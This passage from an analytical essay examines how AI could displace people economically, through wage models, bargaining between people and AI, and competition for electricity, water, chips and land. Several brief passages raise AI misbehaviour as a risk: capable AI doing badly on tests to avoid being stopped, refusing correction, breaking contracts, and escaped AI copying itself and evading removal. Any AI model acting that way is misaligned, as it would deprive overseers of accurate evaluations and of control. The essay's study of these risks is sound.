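Two economic models show how far wages could fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and assumes that machines can do the simpler ones, up to a limit that rises over time. People earn more than machines while they are scarce compared with the tasks that only they can do. Eventually so few of these tasks remain that some people have to compete with machines for other tasks. From then on, a worker earns only as much as a machine that does the same work.

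Wages can rise for a long time before they collapse, so workers could have good reason for optimism until just before the fall. In one example, the economy has ten times as much machinery as labour, measured by the work each can do. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before that share reaches 91 per cent.

Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within 20 years. With their parameters, wages fall from about 1.4 units to 0.5, while output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year. Adding an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, limits how many machines are worth building, and wages eventually settle even lower, at 0.14. Wages fall even if some tasks can only ever be done by people, provided that those tasks' share of the total keeps shrinking towards zero. Society could prevent the fall by reserving enough work for people,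 such as the jobs of priests and judges.

The model doesn't include a subsistence cost, so it can't show whether people could live on these wages. A fall of 90 per cent would leave someone earning $200 a day with $20, and someone earning $5 a day with 50 cents. If prices stayed the same, the first person might be able to live on what was left, but the second could not.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a ceiling on wages in a model where computing grows without limit:

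highest wage = price of computing × computing needed to do the same work

For the doctor, this is $2,000 × 1/5 = $400 while computing is scarce and $50 × 1/5 = $10 once it is not. Restrepo expects the price of computing to settle at a constant level above zero. This contradicts both the pessimist who thinks cheap computing makes human work worthless and Smith, who thinks the value of computing, and human wages with it, can keep rising without limit.

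People don't have a speciality to themselves in this model either, because an AI economy would do some of every job that growth depends on, including the jobs people do. Similarly, Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one usually makes both kinds of goods, and its costs set the price of each.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains, each working at the higher figure, would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to the computers' total.

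Nevertheless, Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before any AI existed. Suppose a thousand people move to an island where AI is banned and work as people did before AI. If they could earn more on the island than in the AI economy, employers outside would have to raise wages to keep them. But the argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land is scarce too, the islanders would have to pay for the island, and AI companies may also want it for a data centre.

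Restrepo acknowledges this problem and replies that people's wages and land income together would still rise, because people own the land. He may well be right, but his argument relies on income from land rather than wages alone, so it doesn't help a worker who owns no land. Thompson and colleagues also warn that people might gain from full automation compared with none but lose compared with today's partial automation, and that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

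### When does an AI have a reason to pay?

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni treats people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. He is interested in mutualism, where each is better off than it would be without the other. He asks how much an AI would have to need people for trade to leave people as well off as they were without AI.

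His answer depends on two numbers. The first, x_h, is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before AI. If AI makes resources 4 times as productive when people use them, people need only 1/4 of them. The second, θ (theta), is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people.

Consider an AI that cares only about its own output. With people's help it works at full productivity, but it has to leave them a share x of the resources, so it produces 1 − x of the maximum. Without them it could use everything but would produce only θ of the maximum. It therefore prefers to trade only if x is less than 1 − θ. Since people need at least x_h, both sides can gain only if

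θ < 1 − x_h

If people need a quarter of all resources, trade works while independence is below 0.75. At 100 times the productivity, they need only 1 per cent, and trade works up to 0.99. This assumes that the same share is also enough to keep the human workforce and its institutions running. If that took a larger share, the larger share would replace x_h in the condition.

The condition doesn't depend on the AI's raw ability, because making the AI a thousand times more capable multiplies its output by a thousand both with and without people's help. So people could keep trading with an extremely capable AI as long as it still needed them for a little over 1 per cent of its output. If the AI were fully independent, however, people would add nothing to its output, and it would lose by leaving them any land or energy, however little.

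Comparative advantage guarantees only that people add something to output, so θ is below 1. To keep their old standard of living, they have to add more than they need. Competition between AI systems for human workers doesn't change this, because no AI would bid more for workers than they add to its output.

People can end up worse off even when the AI depends heavily on them. Suppose resources become 4 times as productive, a tenth of them is enough to sustain the human workforce, and people would lose 30 per cent of their old welfare if negotiations broke down. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, would then leave people about 30 per cent worse off than before AI. This holds even if the AI could produce nothing without them, because people accept any offer that leaves them better off than a breakdown would.

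Workers may also undercut one another. If an AI needs a thousand technicians and a million people can do the work, it doesn't have to pay them what the work is worth. Mohseni finds that only people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the chip supply, keep their leverage. In his example, a small group of such people stays better off until the AI is almost independent, long after everyone else has begun to depend on its goodwill. People could then be richer on average than before AI, even though most of them were poorer.

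### Threats

People could also get a share by threatening to do damage. Let γ be the cost they could impose if negotiations failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. People can then stay as well off as before only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose people need a quarter of all resources and independence has reached 0.9. They add only a tenth to output, which isn't enough for the AI to share with them. If they could also destroy a fifth of output, perhaps by cutting power lines, the AI would lose 0.3 by fighting. That is more than the quarter people need, so it would rather share. But it would be better off if people didn't exist, so this is no longer mutualism.

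People's threat to destroy output weakens as AI grows. If they can destroy half a unit, that is half the output of an AI that produces 1 unit but only a twentieth of the output of one that produces 10. An AI fully independent of people would still leave them a quarter of the resources if it produced 1 unit, but not if it produced 10.

Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI needs people less as it becomes more capable and that the damage people can do doesn't keep pace. Either assumption could be wrong. People may keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for, and an AI economy might have a few vulnerable points, such as large transformers, whose loss would do more damage as the economy grew. But people can't count on either, because the AI or its owners could fix a known weakness.

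### How much would an AI have to care?

Once people have no leverage, they keep their old standard of living only if the AI values their welfare. Mohseni writes the weight it puts on human welfare as α, which has nothing to do with the competition coefficients. At α = 0 the AI cares only about its own goal, and at α = 1 only about people. Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κ·x_h of its own goal, where κ (kappa) is how much it could achieve with all the resources. People gain b_H, their welfare before AI. The AI gives up the resources only if it values the gain more than the loss, so a fully independent AI needs at least

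α ≥ κ·x_h / (κ·x_h + b_H)

In Mohseni's units, b_H is about 0.63. If people need a quarter of all resources, the minimum is 0.28 when κ is 1, 0.80 when κ is 10 and 0.975 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units chosen for the two kinds of value, but in any fixed units the minimum approaches 1 as κ grows, so a very capable AI that cares about people almost completely might still not care enough to leave them the resources they need.

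That conclusion depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to it relative to its value to people. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might satisfy this premise, because there is always another digit. One that wants to run a railway well does not, because beyond some point more land wouldn't improve the trains.

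The requirement also stops rising if people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's abilities grow. If AI makes resources 100 times as productive for people whenever κ is 100, the requirement stays at 0.61 instead of approaching 1. Mohseni replies that people need physical land, food and energy, and that there is a limit to how much technology can reduce the amounts they need. This seems right for food, but it is unclear how near that limit is.

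An AI that cared enough would also have to survive competition from AI variants that kept everything for themselves. Mohseni treats this problem separately.

### Living on what one owns

Retired people produce little and still live comfortably, because they own savings and the law protects them. Robin Hanson would extend this to everybody. In a 2009 essay, as Mohseni summarises it, Hanson argues that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values. Under such a law, people could live on retirement income from what they own, even if they had no useful skills and the AI didn't care about them.

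An obvious worry is that people would gradually lose out to owners who save more. Suppose all wealth earns 7 per cent a year. AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend 5 of the 7 points and reinvest the other 2. AI-controlled wealth starts at 1 per cent of the total, so people own 99 times as much. For AI to reach 99 per cent, the ratio between the two has to change by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. With continuous growth and a gap of 5 percentage points, the time this takes is

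ln(9,801) / 0.05 ≈ 184 years

The table tracks both sides. Its last column assumes that the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, which would happen if land stayed a constant fraction of it.

| Years | AI's share of wealth | Human wealth, compared with the start | Land people could buy with it, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | the same | 100% |
| 50 | 11% | 2.7 times | 90% |
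| 92 | 50% | 6.3 times | 50% |
| 136 | 90% | 15 times | 10% |
| 184 | 99% | 40 times | 1% |

For the first 50 years hardly anybody would notice that people's share of wealth was shrinking. After 184 years people would own only 1 per cent of all wealth, but that would be 40 times as much as they had at the start. If the prices of food, housing and energy hadn't changed, they could buy 40 times as much of each. A shrinking share harms people only if the price of what they need rises faster than their income.

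Land could become unaffordable even as people's incomes grow. If people began by spending a tenth of their income on the land that feeds and houses them, the same land would take all of their income after 136 years. By then their income could buy 15 times as much of the goods whose prices had stayed the same, but they would soon be unable to afford a place to live.

Renters would be the first to suffer. People who already owned enough land would be safe only if they kept it, which is what Korinek and Stiglitz's ban on sales is meant to ensure. People could also reinvest everything above a fixed standard of living, and their wealth would eventually grow almost as fast as the AI's. But that only works for those who already own something, and a large part of humanity owns very little.

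### Who would protect the property?

The saving example depends on AI systems being able to own wealth, which the law doesn't currently allow. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to change that to make humans safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they expect AI systems that can pursue long-term plans to have goals people don't want, which would put the two sides in strategic competition and could lead to catastrophic violence.

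*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In a commentary for LawAI, Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations and nation-states, which are also powerful and not human, already have these rights. Contracts would let people and AI make many small trades over a long period, so both would have more to gain from continuing to trade than from fighting. A right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protections some animals have, would do little for human safety.

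The proposal might well make war less likely while both sides have something to sell. But it could make peaceful displacement more likely, because an AI that can own property can save money and outbid people for land. It would also remove one of Korinek's conditions for human survival, that machines own no property. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems, which, in a passage Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans". Those systems would gain almost nothing from further trade, so they would lose little by breaking a contract.

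Hanson's retired people are an imperfect comparison for a similar reason. Retired people vote, have children in work, and live among workers who expect to retire one day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and others, makes this point more broadly. As Mohseni describes it, the paper argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. If AI can fill all these roles, institutions could stop looking after people without any rebellion.

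Mohseni notes that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. This supports the argument Kulveit and his co-authors make, but Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least for decades and while citizens still run them.

Mohseni objects to relying on law because somebody has to enforce it. If people no longer have any leverage, either another AI must enforce the law, in which case its attitude to people matters, or the AI itself must have some built-in restraint, which is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, its owners take its place in the model, and everybody else depends on how much those owners care about them. Strong property law could still protect people in either case, but that protection would depend on somebody's values,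 which Hanson hoped it wouldn't.

The timing of any agreement therefore matters. Suppose people have 60 units of income today and could have 100 if they allowed AI to become independent, with plenty left over for the AI. But once independent, the AI would have no reason to give them more than 40. If it can't make a binding promise now, people do better to stop its development, even though both sides would be better off with a binding deal. Mohseni concludes that people should negotiate binding terms while they can still halt the transition.

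People also have to know when to stop an AI. If they stop every AI that tests as highly capable, any capable AI that wants to continue, even a well-meaning one, has a reason to do badly on the tests. The tests could then become useless when people most need them. Mohseni suggests not basing the decision on capability alone, and tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people.

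### An AI that needs nothing from people

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has argued for granting AI systems more freedom, is more hopeful because, as Mohseni reports his argument, an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. A factory owner has a motive to control workers because he depends on them, but an AI that wanted nothing from people would lack that motive and could leave them alone. Satisfying people who care only about consumption would also take a small share of a very rich economy's output, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have.

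Mohseni agrees with much of this. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching anything people use, people lose nothing when trade ends and would be about as well off as before AI. But he adds that people may want more than consumption. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to accept correction, and even an AI with limited goals has a reason to refuse if correction would stop it from reaching those goals. An AI would have to care more about people to accept more effective oversight.

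Barnett's argument also requires that the AI not compete with people for resources. An AI with no use for people's work may still outbid them for land, energy and materials. If its goals are insatiable, it will always have a use for more of these.

Mohseni represents people's loss by δ (delta), the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that disappears if they and the AI stop cooperating. If the AI is fully independent, doesn't care about people and has nothing to fear from them, what happens to them depends entirely on δ. If δ is 0, they keep what they had. If it is 0.3, they are considerably worse off but alive. They could die out only if it is close to 1. Mohseni assumes a value for δ rather than calculating one, so his model shows when people lose their bargaining position but not whether they die out. That depends on how much AI would take of the land, energy and water people need to live.

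## Which resources do people and AI systems compete for now?

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services, used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025. AI probably accounted for a little under a third of that. Worldwide, AI therefore takes very little from people so far, but its consumption is growing much faster than supply and has already raised prices in some places and for some goods.

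### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024. They used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

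The IEA has slightly raised its projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030. Its 2025 base case was 945 TWh, according to its *Energy demand from AI*. The *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (2026) reports a forecast of about 33,600 TWh for world consumption by then, so data centres would use about 3 per cent of it.

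AI's share is harder to measure because the statistics are broken down by type of building, not type of computing. Data centres built around specialised AI chips used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, about half a per cent of the world's electricity. In the new outlook, these centres account for three quarters of the growth to 2030, when they would use about 540 TWh, or 1.6 per cent. Some AI also runs in ordinary data centres, so AI's true figures are probably a little higher.

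The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. AI-focused data centres still used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because more people used AI, and they used it for tasks that need more energy. Generating a video or running an agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a short question.

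So far, electricity supply is growing by much more than data centres need. World consumption should rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, and data centres account for less than a tenth of that rise. Solar output alone should grow by about 600 TWh in 2026, which is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, expects the world to add 12,000 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 in the last ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026).

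This comfortable position wouldn't last through many years of rapid growth. If AI's electricity use kept growing by 50 per cent a year from 150 TWh, its annual increase would exceed 1,100 TWh in 2033. From then on, everybody else would have to use less unless the world built power stations faster than planned. At 30 per cent a year, close to the IEA's projection, that would happen in 2039. Neither date is a forecast, because shortages of chips and turbines would probably slow AI's growth first, and high prices would encourage more supply.

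### Who pays for the power?

Electricity is expensive to move over long distances, so a local shortage can hurt people even when the world has plenty. PJM runs the grid for an area stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, including the data centres of Northern Virginia. It uses auctions to set what it pays power stations for promising to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed most of the rise to data centres. Typical household bills in New Jersey rose 17 to 20 per cent in June 2025, largely because of the higher auction price.

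Those families were competing with data centres for the same power stations. But many of the data centres in the monitor's calculation existed only in forecasts. PJM had also changed its auction rules, old power stations were closing, and new ones were waiting years for a connection. The same number of data centres would have raised bills much less if new power stations had been approved more quickly.

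The IEA explains that a data centre can make electricity cheaper for its neighbours where the grid has spare capacity, because a large and steady customer spreads the fixed costs over more sales. Prices tend to rise where capacity is already tight. National figures show no general surge so far. Average wholesale prices in the United States, which has more data centres than any other country, were broadly stable in the second quarter of 2026, while those in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30 per cent because war in the Middle East had disrupted gas supplies.

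Regulators also decide how to divide the cost of new lines. Suppose a utility with a million households spends $600 million on a line for one data centre. If households pay half of it over twenty years, each pays $15 a year before interest. If the regulator charges the data centre the full cost, households pay nothing. The data centre uses the same amount of power in both cases, so a higher household bill can be evidence of a bad tariff rather than of scarcity.

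If power did become scarce, AI companies could outbid almost anyone. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build, including the computers, or about $9,000 a year when spread over five years. The electricity to run a kilowatt all year costs about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total cost of the data centre by about 7 per cent. A family that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay another $800 a year.

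During the gas crisis of 2026, high prices cut consumption most in poorer countries that import liquefied gas, such as Pakistan and Bangladesh, according to the IEA. AI didn't cause that shortage, but a shortage it did cause would probably fall on people in the same countries, even if AI used only a small share of the world's electricity at the time.

Officials can ration electricity by refusing new connections as well as through prices. In Texas, large new users, most of them data centres, had asked to connect 63 GW by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The highest demand the Texas grid had ever met was 85 GW. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. The requests greatly overstate the competition, because a developer can apply for several sites and build on one or none. The pause is more informative because it shows that people can still refuse AI more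 electricity. In the competition equations, such a refusal lowers the AI population's carrying capacity. It is unclear whether officials would keep refusing once much of the state's income depended on data centres.

### Water

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. If every data centre had evaporated 2 litres for each kilowatt-hour it used, which is more than most do, the total for 2025 would have been about one cubic kilometre. Farms take roughly 2,800 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and wells. Power stations also evaporate water to generate the data centres' electricity, but even if they evaporated several times as much as the data centres, the total would be tiny compared with what farms take.

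Disputes over water are nearly always local. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city went to court to stop a newspaper from obtaining the figure and dropped the case a year later. Google had meanwhile agreed to pay nearly $30 million for new water works. Residents had good reason to object to the secrecy, but the dispute is weak evidence of a lasting conflict over water, because the supply could grow once somebody paid to expand it.

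Data centres can also avoid the problem at little cost. Some cool with air or reuse the same water, which takes more electricity. Near the sea, a company could desalinate 2 litres with about 0.007 kilowatt-hours, less than 1 per cent of the electricity used by the equipment that water helps to cool. Farmers can't afford to do the same, because a kilogram of irrigated wheat may need 1,000 litres, and the electricity to desalinate that much would cost more than the wheat sells for. So if a data centre and a farm depended on the same dry river, the data centre would outbid the farm, but a rule requiring the data centre to get its water elsewhere would cost the company very little.

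### Chips and capital

People and AI systems compete most clearly for computer memory. AI chips need a kind called high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make from the same silicon wafers as the memory in phones and laptops. A gigabyte of it takes about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a factory that could make 100 units of ordinary memory moves 30 per cent of its wafers to AI memory, it produces 10 units for AI and 70 for everyone else. Each unit of AI memory displaces about three units of ordinary memory, so the coefficient in the competition equations is about 3.

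The shortage of computer memory is a good small example of displacement. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. People don't need laptops to survive, and the shortage should ease because manufacturers can build a new chip factory in about two years.

The supply of some chip materials is harder to increase. Silicon is one of the most common elements on Earth, but chip factories also need helium to cool their equipment, and nothing else works as well for advanced chips. Hospitals use helium too, in MRI scanners. Most helium comes from a few natural gas fields, so it is fairly close to being an irreproducible factor. Qatar supplied about a third of it until missiles damaged its plants in the 2026 war. That damage, rather than demand from AI, caused the sudden shortage that year.

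AI's share of capital is growing faster than its share of any other resource. Investment in data centres reached $565 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, and the IEA expects another $4 trillion by 2030. The 2025 figure is about 2 per cent of the roughly $30 trillion the world invests each year in everything from houses to factories. It is also well above the $400 billion a year that the world spends on its electricity grids, according to Infobae. The IEA thinks grid spending needs to rise by about half.

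Money is not scarce in the way land is, because people can save more and those who lend to AI companies expect to be repaid with interest. The competition is for what the money buys. A builder who needs a transformer for a new housing estate joins the same queue as the data centres, and the average wait is two to three years. More transformer factories would shorten the wait. As with memory, people lose out for a few years because demand grew faster than production.

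### The land behind a person and a machine

Food is the resource people can least do without, and growing it takes land. If AI runs on solar power, it needs land mainly to generate that power. Comparing these two uses of land in physical terms requires some assumptions, each of which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A person eats about 2,500 kilocalories a day, which is a continuous 120 watts. At the average wheat yield of about 3.5 tonnes per hectare a year, 770 square metres would supply those calories. People use about 1,950 square metres of cropland each, not counting grazing land, because they feed some crops to animals, turn some into fuel and waste a good deal.

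Suppose that one AI instance uses all of an eight-chip server and draws 10 kilowatts all year, including cooling. A solar farm in a sunny place can supply about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so the instance needs 1,000 square metres of solar farm. It uses more than 80 times as much power as a person gets from food, but only about half as much land as a person's share of cropland, because solar panels are about 60 times as efficient as wheat at turning sunlight into usable energy.

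An instance with its solar panels on cropland therefore uses about half as much farmland as a person, while one with its panels in a desert uses none. This ratio is a rough estimate of the competition coefficient for farmland, and the choice of site is likely to change it more than any improvement in chips.

On these assumptions, the 150 TWh that AI-focused centres used in 2025 would run about 1.7 million instances. The solar panels needed to power them would cover 1,700 square kilometres, equal to about 0.01 per cent of the world's 16 million square kilometres of cropland. The table shows how much AI would have to grow for its panels to cover larger shares, if they were all built on cropland and the technology did not improve.

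| Cropland under panels | AI electricity use per year | Compared with 2025 | Years at 50% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14,000 TWh | 93 times | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 140,000 TWh | 930 times | 17 | 26 |
| All | 1,400,000 TWh | 9,300 times | 23 | 35 |

Losing 1 per cent of cropland would hardly matter, since farmers could make up for it with slightly better yields. Losing 10 per cent would be serious but would not have to cause hunger, because people could feed less grain to animals. So AI's electricity use would have to grow several hundredfold, to a few times the world's present total, before its solar panels could take enough land to limit food production. Hunger could come earlier if higher energy prices made food more expensive, because the poorest families already spend much of their income on food.

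The numbers of years in the last two columns are surprisingly small because steady percentage growth compounds. No industry has grown by 50 per cent a year for anywhere near that long at such a scale. To cover a tenth of the world's cropland, companies would have to build about 64 TW of panels, assuming a panel's average output is a quarter of its peak. That is more than five times the 12,000 GW that Birol expects from all power sources in the next decade.

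### Deserts and space

In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi accepts that people and AI now compete for land, and that people could in principle be "paneled out" by solar panels. But he argues that the two will eventually separate, because machines don't need food, fresh air or mild weather, and their panels don't have to be on farmland. He compares people and AI to trees and grass. Trees usually win the contest for sunlight, but grass survives above the treeline, where it is too cold for trees.

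Bardi's treeline for AI depends first on the weather, because solar panels work best on flat, dry, sunny land. Few people have ever lived in such places, which include the Sahara, the Atacama and central Australia. Panels do badly in rainforests, in the far north and under monsoon clouds. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. If so, niche overlap in land is far from complete. In Korinek's model, people survive if machines have no use for the scarce resources that human consumption depends on.

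The Sahara alone covers about 9 million square kilometres. On the assumptions above, it could power AI at more than 5,000 times its 2025 size without using any farmland.

In the longer run, Bardi expects AI to move into orbit. Sunlight there delivers 1,360 watts per square metre without nights or clouds, compared with about 200 at the best sites on the ground. He estimates the real advantage is ten- to fifteenfold. AI systems would still need metals, but they might get many of them from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where lifting a load into space takes less energy than on Earth. He admits that waste heat and radiation are difficult engineering problems and that nobody knows how good the minerals there are.

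This argument is flawed because companies use the cheapest resources first, and the cheapest land to build on is often not the emptiest. Bardi himself says that solar farms need accessible land near power lines. Much of the Sahara lacks the roads and power lines that serve a flat field outside a city in Spain or northern India. People farm some of the sunniest places on Earth, including the Nile valley and California's Central Valley.

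Space has a similar problem, because better sunlight saves only the cost of power. In a sunny desert, supplying an average of one kilowatt takes about 4 kilowatts of panels, which cost perhaps $4,000. Batteries might double that. The data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so even free electricity would save less than a fifth of the total, and the company would have to launch everything and do without repair crews. Companies might still go into orbit to avoid local opposition and long waits for grid connections. They would be responding to rules on Earth, which suggests that people could speed up the separation by making farmland expensive or unavailable to data centres.

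A population that finds better land elsewhere may still exploit the old land. People have cleared much of the African forests where chimpanzees and bonobos live for farms, timber and mines, and both species are endangered. People did this without wanting to live in trees, which is Bardi's explanation for why the apes have kept a foothold there. An AI industry that got most of its power in orbit could still dig up Ukraine for a metal it needed.

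The people in Bardi's future also have far fewer resources than people today. AI has mined the remaining minerals, and a smaller human population recycles the ruins of the previous civilisation, perhaps as farmers. Bardi finds this acceptable and thinks the population would be falling anyway, but it would still count as displacement.

Large-scale industry could also harm people without using land they need. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, the IEA expects carbon emissions from data centres to rise by 70 per cent by 2030. Coal would supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres that year, and gas about 60 per cent in the United States. But the IEA expects data centres to produce only about 2 per cent of the power sector's emissions even in 2035.

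All the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so AI at a vastly larger scale would heat the Earth as much as the greenhouse gases people have added. Those gases trap roughly 3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 1,500 TW in total. AI run on nuclear power would release that much heat at about 90,000 times its 2025 size, which it would reach after 28 years of growth at 50 per cent a year. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, and computers in orbit would add almost none.

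Machines that don't need fresh air or a mild climate compete with people for fewer things, but they also lose little when either gets worse. A company that employs people has some interest in the air its staff breathe, but a fully automated one would protect the air only if the law required it or its owners cared.

### Can the competition be measured?

Ecologists often judge a species' prospects from a few warning signs instead of predicting its exact numbers. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method for judging the risks from AI applications. It illustrates the method with three indicators derived from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses the method's limitations and possible contribution to AI policy.

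This is a sensible use of such models, since an indicator can be useful even when a long-range forecast would be worthless. The recovery tests in the competition equations could also serve as indicators. Nobody can say when AI might fill its environment, but researchers could check every year whether an average new instance takes up more or less of people's room. They would need to know where its power comes from, what was grown on the land before and who else wanted the chips, and companies publish only some of this.

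Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, went further and fitted Lotka–Volterra equations to the Chinese economy. They used yearly figures from 2016 to 2023 for AI capital, physical capital and labour. With A for AI capital and P for physical capital, both in billions of yuan, their first pair of equations is approximately

dA/dt = A · (3.85 − 0.0070·A − 0.000048·P)

dP/dt = P · (4.93 − 0.000126·P + 0.0078·A)

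The minus sign before the last term in the first equation means that physical capital slows the growth of AI capital. The plus sign in the second means that AI capital speeds up the growth of physical capital. Wang and Hu found the same pattern for AI and labour. They conclude that AI is the "prey" in both relationships, feeding investment and wages while suffering only weakly in return. (Their table of interaction types has the signs for competition and mutualism the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect the result.)

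The evidence for this is thin, though it would be encouraging if it were right, since AI would be adding to what people earn instead of taking it. AI capital here means the size of the AI market, estimated from the money raised by AI companies. Physical capital is a year's investment, not the stock of buildings and machines. Labour is the total wage bill of urban workers, which can rise because more people move to the cities even if nobody gets a raise.

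Each equation is also estimated from only seven year-to-year changes, and all three series rose every year. The fitted values for physical capital are off by 1.25 per cent on average. Assuming that physical capital grew by 4.6 per cent every year, with no influence from AI, gives an average error of about 1.5 per cent. A close fit to a series that rises this smoothly is therefore almost no evidence of what caused the rise.

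The growth rates are another reason to be cautious about the model. Wang and Hu set them after the regression, from the gap between fitted and actual values. Taken literally, they mean that without any crowding, AI capital would multiply 47-fold in a year and physical capital 139-fold. Actual investment grew by a few per cent a year, so the model's crowding terms have to cancel nearly all of that growth. One of those terms is the supposedly weak effect of physical capital on AI. Its coefficient looks tiny only because physical capital is about 250 times as large as AI capital. Multiplied by the amount of physical capital, it cancels nearly two thirds of AI's growth rate.

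The long-run predictions already look wrong. In the model, AI capital settles at 198 billion yuan alongside physical capital, or at 187 billion alongside labour. It had reached 213.7 billion in 2023, so it should since have shrunk and levelled off. Worldwide, AI investment and electricity use have instead grown rapidly, though China could in principle be an exception.

A fit like this can reasonably estimate next year's figures while conditions stay much the same. It can't determine the carrying capacity of an industry that is still expanding, because data from early growth are compatible with very different ceilings. Gause could measure how each species grew alone before he put them together, but nobody has observed China's recent economy without AI, or its AI companies without workers. The coefficients also combine the effects of technology and government policy, as Wang and Hu suggest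 when they credit Chinese regulation for the stable outcome, so a change in policy could alter them suddenly.

Wang and Hu also advise that training programmes and minimum wages may do little for workers in the long run, because the terms in the AI equation determine almost all of the final wage bill. The most influential of these terms measures how much labour slows AI down. The equations contain no land, food or electricity, so they can't show whether people are losing any of these to AI.

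## Would selection favour AI systems that keep resources from people?

Suppose a developer builds an AI that willingly leaves people the land and energy they need. Its instances have fewer resources for making copies of themselves than instances of a rival design that leaves people nothing. If the rival spreads faster, most AI systems could eventually descend from it, even if nobody wanted that. But developers might refuse to copy the rival, or buyers might prefer the AI that treats them well, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides which designs spread.

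### What natural selection needs

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin proposed that natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold. The members of a population differ from one another (variation), their offspring resemble them (inheritance), and some kinds leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction). A population can meet these conditions without having genes or being alive.

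Computer programs can meet all three conditions. In Avida, a widely used platform for studying digital evolution, small programs copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for memory and processor time. According to *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, the program that copies itself fastest in the current conditions comes to dominate the population. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes a similar system, Tierra, in which parasites, parasites of those parasites, and a kind of deception evolved.

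Commercial AI systems differ from these programs because companies do the copying. An AI instance inherits everything from the model it runs, since copying software introduces almost no errors. A new model inherits less from the one before it. Engineers keep some of the design, data and training methods, replace the rest, and borrow ideas from rival companies, so a new model can descend from many earlier ones.

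In a market, an AI lineage reproduces when somebody pays to run more instances of it or to train its successor. Suppose one lineage's instances double every year while another's increase by 50%. If the faster lineage starts with a tenth of the total, it will have more than half after eight years, even though the slower one also keeps growing.

| Population | Who makes the copies | What the copies inherit | What makes a kind common |
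|---|---|---|---|
| Avida programs | the programs themselves | code, with mutations | fast copying |
| Dogs | mostly breeders | genes | traits that breeders want |
| AI that a company sells | the company | design, data and training methods | sales and investment |
| AI that anyone can download | users with suitable computers | the trained model and any changes to it | popularity with users |
| AI that has escaped | the AI itself | the trained model and any changes to it | fast copying and avoiding removal |

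AI lineages therefore already undergo selection in Lewontin's sense, but his conditions don't determine which traits selection favours. A design could become common because it is useful, cheap, addictive or hard to remove.

### Hendrycks's argument

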